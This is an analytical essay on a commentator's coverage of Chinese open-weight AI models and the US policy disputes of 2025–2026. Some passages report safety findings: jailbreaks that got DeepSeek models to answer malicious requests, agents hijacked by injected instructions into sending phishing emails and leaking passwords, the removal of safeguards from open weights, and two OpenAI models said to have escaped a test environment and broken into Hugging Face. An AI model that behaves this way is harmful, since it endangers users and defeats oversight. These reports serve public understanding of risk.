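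Roth is right about models that are already out. Thousands of people have copies of R1, and neither DeepSeek nor any government can get them all back. The supply of new models is less secure, because it depends on companies willing to give away expensive work and a government willing to let them. Amodei told ChinaTalk that companies often stop releasing weights when they need to make a profit. Graylin says that by summer 2026, Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba were keeping at least some of their models closed. He also says Chinese officials initially reprimanded Liang for giving away such a good model and relented only when they saw how well the world had received it. Xi has since endorsed openness, but Schneider noticed that Xi also asked for AI to be "safe and controllable", which would give him grounds to change his mind.

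Roth adds that open-source AI is "more secure than we realize", which he explains means that it's unlikely to go away. He doesn't consider whether it is safe, and the video doesn't cover misuse, censorship or alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend). The short description of his March 2025 video on DeepSeek doesn't mention those topics either.

Safety researchers see the permanence that Roth celebrates as the main danger. A company running a closed model can ban a user, fix a weakness for everyone at once, or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this once others have copies of the weights. People who have the weights can also remove the model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests.

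How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had tested whether models would give out hard-to-find information about biological weapons, and that a DeepSeek model had done worse than basically any other, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He gave no figures. He didn't think the models of early 2025 were dangerous in this way, but he thought they might be within a year or two. He also thought the distinction between open and closed models was somewhat overblown, since a weak model does little harm either way and a powerful closed one could be stolen.

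The delay before open models catch up gives defenders some time to prepare. The British government's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used a Chinese open model to investigate a break-in in July 2026.

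### Tests of DeepSeek's safeguards

CAISI published the most detailed official comparison of DeepSeek's safeguards with American ones on 30 September 2025. It tested R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1 against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, using 19 public and private benchmarks. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but it did far worse than the American ones:

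- When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models responded to 8%.
- CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.

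CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models. Five months earlier, in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), the House Select Committee on the CCP had accused DeepSeek of covertly censoring answers and sending its app users' data to China. Running the models on one's own computer avoids sending data to DeepSeek, but it does not remove political slant learned in training.

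CAISI is not neutral, since its job includes advancing American leadership in AI. The Commerce Secretary used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". In 2025 the agency reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5 mini. But CAISI has also published findings that favour China. By May 2026 it had found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, in an evaluation that covered ability and cost but not safeguards.

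Later tests suggest that DeepSeek was partly responsible for its poor results. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded another Chinese company's open-weight model and ran it on its own servers. GLM-5.2 refused most overtly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did. CAISI called these results a lower bound on the potential for misuse because it tested only what people could achieve by prompting and left the model's built-in safeguards in place.

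### China and American safety rules

Roth's point about China resembles a common argument against regulating AI in the United States. Six days before his video, Alexandr Wang told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* connects the advertisement with an essay in which the investor Marc Andreessen opposed safety regulation and called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

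That argument conflates three claims: that American rules can't stop Chinese companies from releasing models, that such rules are therefore pointless, and that China wouldn't slow down if the United States did. Roth makes only the first claim in the video. It is largely true, although the US government can make releases harder by restricting chips or banning business with Chinese labs.

Sebastian Mallaby, Schneider's host in the July 2026 conversation, made a good case that the rules were pointless. If the United States holds back its own companies while China keeps releasing weights, he argued, the threat from Chinese models grows but American defences don't. He concluded that the United States should go slowly and safely everywhere or nowhere. Schneider replied that a lead is still useful, because companies can use the best American models to find and fix software flaws before Chinese models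 are good enough to exploit them. Mallaby answered that this was an argument for racing.

Mallaby's argument is strongest for rules that delay powerful models, but many safety rules have other purposes. Graylin lists liability for harm, deepfake labelling and child protection, all of which address harm that American products can cause whatever China does. American labs can also have accidents, as when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Better containment would have prevented the break-in regardless of what Chinese labs were releasing.

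Amodei told ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would "just jump ahead" if America slowed down. He said both countries had strong economic and military reasons to continue, no authority stood above them, and, as he understood it, China had shown little interest when Americans approached it about safety. He still wanted time for safety work, so he proposed using export controls to build a lead of perhaps two years and spending six months of it making AI safe. By Schneider's estimate of the gap in July 2026, those six months would have used up the entire lead.

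Graylin calls the idea that China won't slow down "complete BS". He says China regulates AI more than the United States or even Europe, and that its internet regulator has checked 700 or 800 models before release. But he also says these rules haven't slowed Chinese companies much, which is a good reason to think America could regulate without falling behind. It doesn't show that China would hold back its most powerful models. Schneider describes Beijing's attitude up to 2025 as "benign neglect", with little concern beyond whether models talked about Tiananmen.

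Graylin thinks Beijing cares more about getting "good enough" AI into most of China's industry than about building superhuman AI first. Its reluctance to buy H200s is better evidence for this view, because a government desperate to be first would presumably take the best chips it could get. But a government planning for a longer race might also turn down foreign chips to strengthen its own suppliers.

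In his essay, Graylin explains the disagreement using game theory. He says Washington treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does. He thinks the commercial side is closer to a stag hunt. Two hunters who cooperate can catch a stag that feeds both for a month, while a hunter alone can catch only a hare, which lasts a week. Anyone who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. With those numbers, a hunter should cooperate if the other is more than about one in four likely to join in. Trust can therefore change the best choice, which it can't do in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. But Graylin accepts that national security, the part Amodei worries about most, looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, though a repeated one in which cooperation can still be worthwhile.

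Nobody yet knows what China would do if the United States slowed down substantially. Schneider warns against assuming that China's policy is fixed, since the Trump administration dismissed AI safety until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed it in April 2026, and then began restricting releases. There are small signs that China's approach is changing. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of security testing. A researcher quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May to begin an official dialogue on AI, the first in two years.

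## March 2025 to late 2026: Roth's coverage as Chinese models neared the frontier

Five weeks after Nvidia's shares crashed, Roth was already covering DeepSeek's next model. Under *Deepseek R2 and Wan 2.1*, Roth links a Reuters report of 25 February 2025 with the headline "DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in". (Wan 2.1, the other model in his title, is Alibaba's open-weight video generator.)

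DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and then released V3.1 and V3.2, but R2 still hadn't appeared when V4 came out on 24 April 2026, almost 14 months after Roth's video. By then DeepSeek hardly needed R2. Users of V4 Pro can choose how much the model reasons before answering, so one model handles the tasks that DeepSeek used to divide between V3 and R1.

V4 came in two sizes, both under the MIT licence. According to Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3.2, and Flash has 284 billion. He thought Pro was the largest open-weight model so far and described the pair as "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price". CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag suggests that "almost" was generous, but he was right about the price. A July update to Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026). R1's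 output had cost eight times as much.

In the title of his March video, Roth had predicted that DeepSeek would destroy its rivals. DeepSeek later undercut them on price but didn't outperform them.

### Kimi K2.5 and Roth's own tests

Roth was more careful with a Chinese model in late January 2026, when he tried Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 less than a day after its release. The descriptions here use the wording of two machine-written summaries of the video rather than his own. According to Video Highlight's *KIMI K2.5 AGENT SWARM is INSANE*, he told viewers he was cautious about new open-source models because their benchmark scores are often manipulated. He named one chapter "benchmaxxing", slang for tuning a model to do well on tests. He also cited a commentator, whose name the summaries spell differently, who said earlier Chinese models had scored well but disappointed people in practical use.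 The commentator thought K2.5 might be the exception.

K2.5 certainly had impressive scores. It got 50.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, which was the best result for a single model. It could also split a job among as many as 100 copies of itself, the "agent swarm" of the title. Roth gave it three jobs of his own:

- From screenshots, K2.5 built an online shop for cat accessories. The site worked and looked good.
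- From one prompt, it wrote a browser game similar to Melvor Idle, in which characters keep working while the player is away. The inventory worked well, but the combat needed improvement.
- From a video of a website where smoke follows the mouse, it made a rough but recognizable copy without the smoke.

Tests like these are a sensible response to benchmaxxing, since Moonshot couldn't have prepared K2.5 for Roth's particular requests. But he ran only three and judged the results by eye. Neither summary describes him giving the same tasks to an American model, so the tests show that K2.5 was useful but not how far it was behind American models.

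Roth concluded that open-source models were closing the gap, according to Cognitive Notes. A week later he shared a better measurement from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index. K2.5 had set a record on the index for open-weight models. In LunarCrush's copy of the post, its score is about level with that of OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025, putting K2.5 roughly nine months behind. K2.5 also solved only 4% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics.

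On 12 February Roth relayed a post about GLM-5, a model from Z.ai that had come fourth in a simulation of running a business. The post said China would be ahead by June "if the trends continue", though the people who wrote it went on to say that they didn't expect this to happen. Later that day he wrote in his own words that OpenAI had "just discovered" DeepSeek extracting data from American models, although the memo he was describing was an accusation.

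In the K2.5 video, Roth also looked at each company's share of developer usage on OpenRouter. Google had about 25% of the traffic, Anthropic 17% and OpenAI 14%. DeepSeek, in fifth place, was the highest-ranked Chinese company. He thought K2.5 could gain share quickly if it proved good at coding, as xAI's models had. By July, Chinese models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Roth was right to expect a Chinese surge, but K2.5's developer, Moonshot, didn't lead it.

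But popularity on OpenRouter is weak evidence of a model's ability. Most office work doesn't require the smartest model, as Axios noted, and Tencent's new Hy3 was free on OpenRouter until 21 July. The July ranking also counted individual models, so an American company could miss the top five and still have a large share across several models.

### Kimi K3 before and after its release

Roth returned to Moonshot in mid-July 2026, in a news video that spent about three minutes on rumours about Kimi K3 and another three on a chapter called "China on the Frontier?". The rumoured release date of 15 July and size of 2.5 trillion parameters were both close. K3 came out on 16 July with 2.8 trillion.

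According to Video Highlight's *INSANE AI News*, another machine-written summary, Roth suggested that China might no longer be merely copying Western labs and could even take the lead. He thought K3 would upset expectations if it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6. He expected significant changes to the AI market and regulation if Chinese labs overtook Western ones, but the summary doesn't specify them.

The summary ends with a call for rules like those in finance. This almost certainly comes from the video's last chapter, which is about Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis had proposed that labs submit their most advanced models to a review board 30 days before release. According to Generative AI Art, he wanted the board to test models from every country, open or closed, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. The summary doesn't show whether Roth agreed.

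K3 was very good but not the best. In Arena's blind comparisons, developers preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). It tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's broader text ranking. K3 came fourth in the world, with a score of 57.1, on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest widely available model, and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored higher.

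People disagreed about how far behind this left China. Shen (2026), in the South China Morning Post, put the gap at "a matter of weeks". In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put it at four months or more, and most likely six. He pointed out that K3's benchmark results all came from its maximum-effort setting, which typically used far more tokens than Fable or Sol did on similar tests. He expected K3 to do less well in practice. He added that a preliminary score on Epoch's index put K3 exactly on the trend for Chinese models. His estimate is more convincing than Shen's because it allows for the difference between test scores and everyday use, and because Schneider's estimate that month was also five or six months.

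The gap in months can shrink while the gap in ability grows. Roth's July video covers an analogy for this, the second half of the chessboard. One grain of rice goes on the first square and the number doubles on each square after that, so the early squares hold almost nothing and the later ones hold more than anyone can supply. In the same way, a small lead can become impossible to close. Mowshowitz made a similar point about K3 when he wrote that China was fewer months behind than before, but "the months are denser now".

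The available summaries and posts don't include Roth's verdict on K3 after its release, or his position on DeepSeek V4, the original Kimi K2, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss or the political dispute that K3 set off. He may have discussed any of them in other videos.

### The open-weights dispute of July 2026

The day after K3's release, the White House AI adviser David Sacks cited the model in a post arguing against making American labs seek approval for new models. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block advanced models that failed independent safety tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) interpreted his post as a reply to Anthropic that America would be creating an approval process Beijing would never go through.

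The Trump administration was also reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) gives two reasons for the proposed ban: preventing a crippling cyberattack and protecting the American lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent separately raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, according to Trivium China.

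Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, conceded on X that K3 seemed very good but warned that if open-weight models took over, the result could be "a dystopian hellscape" of "full AI communism". Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes the post. The phrase suggests he was worried that if anyone could download the best models, private companies might not earn enough to train the next ones, and governments might have to fund them instead.

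Moonshot's business is a reason to doubt this. Three days after launching K3, it stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that releasing the weights would let other companies run K3 on their own hardware while Moonshot kept selling access. K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, so most users have to pay somebody to run it. When the weights came out on 27 July, seven companies offered K3 through OpenRouter, and Willison found that most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output.

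K3's licence also lets Moonshot charge larger hosts. Any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. R1's MIT licence has no such condition. K3's licence gives Moonshot some of the commercial protection of a closed model while keeping the weights open, which makes Ball's scenario less likely, at least if other labs copy the licence.

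American companies mostly opposed a ban. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which warned that "premature restrictions" would push innovation abroad and leave the field to China. The Council on Foreign Relations counted 25 companies among the signatories, including Microsoft and Meta. Google and OpenAI signed late, OpenAI within days of Ball's warning about open weights.

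Forlini thought the signatories had business reasons for signing. Open models run on chips that Nvidia sells, and companies like Replit, which builds its coding service on other companies' models, want cheaper models. OpenAI may have feared more government control over what it could release. In June the administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for a time.

Anthropic didn't sign. Sacks and others accused it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. In a reply published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good" (Anthropic, 2026).

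Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce either of the dangers he worried about. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret, so American companies' access to its other models hardly matters. He also feared that criminals or terrorists would use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but such people are unlikely to be "legitimate US businesses". He instead proposed tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

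He disagreed with the letter mainly over whether wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. In software it might, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws first. Amodei's counterexample was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The letter's general claim about safety doesn't cover that case. Amodei admitted that compulsory tests would work only if China took part, but he hoped it would because biological weapons threaten China too.

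The accusation of self-interest is only partly fair. Amodei rejected a ban, which would have protected Anthropic from cheap competitors. Controls on chips and distillation would also hold back those competitors, but he had been calling for chip controls since well before K3. In a proposal that Willison describes, the analyst Ben Thompson instead wanted Congress to stop American AI companies from forbidding distillation in their terms of service, at least for American customers, so that developers could train American open models on the outputs of the best closed ones.

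Beijing was considering limits of its own. According to Trivium China, China's commerce ministry had reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, about export controls that could change how they release weights. For the moment, though, Xi's public support for openness seemed to be having some effect. Alibaba had kept Qwen 3.7 Max closed in May but decided in July to release the weights of its successor, and Thompson suspected that Xi's speech was the reason. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* warns against treating openness as the Chinese labs' main strategy, arguing that most of them want above all to build the best models they can, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

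### Chinese open models in late 2026

Chinese companies kept releasing strong models after K3, and some were surprisingly small. In his January video, Roth had speculated about powerful open models that people could run on their own computers. In August, Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model that can run on a good laptop. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point below an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 60 times as many parameters. Willison called it "truly astonishing", though he found that it overthinks by default.

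Open-weight models were also catching up in dangerous abilities. Anthropic's security researchers gave several models 100 tasks that involved exploiting a software flaw to take control of a program. In results that Willison quotes, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of its attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6%. Earlier models, including GLM-5.2, never succeeded. GLM-5.3 came out in August, about four months after Mythos had alarmed Washington.

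Chinese open models came closest to the top on 23 October, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and promised to release its weights by 4 November. The model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. K3 had scored 57.1 in July, so the index must have become harder since. Public indexes also tend to overstate the ability of Chinese models, judging by CAISI's results for DeepSeek and Mowshowitz's doubts about K3, so the practical gap was probably wider than three points.

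K3.1 Pro held second place for less than a month. By 17 November, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).
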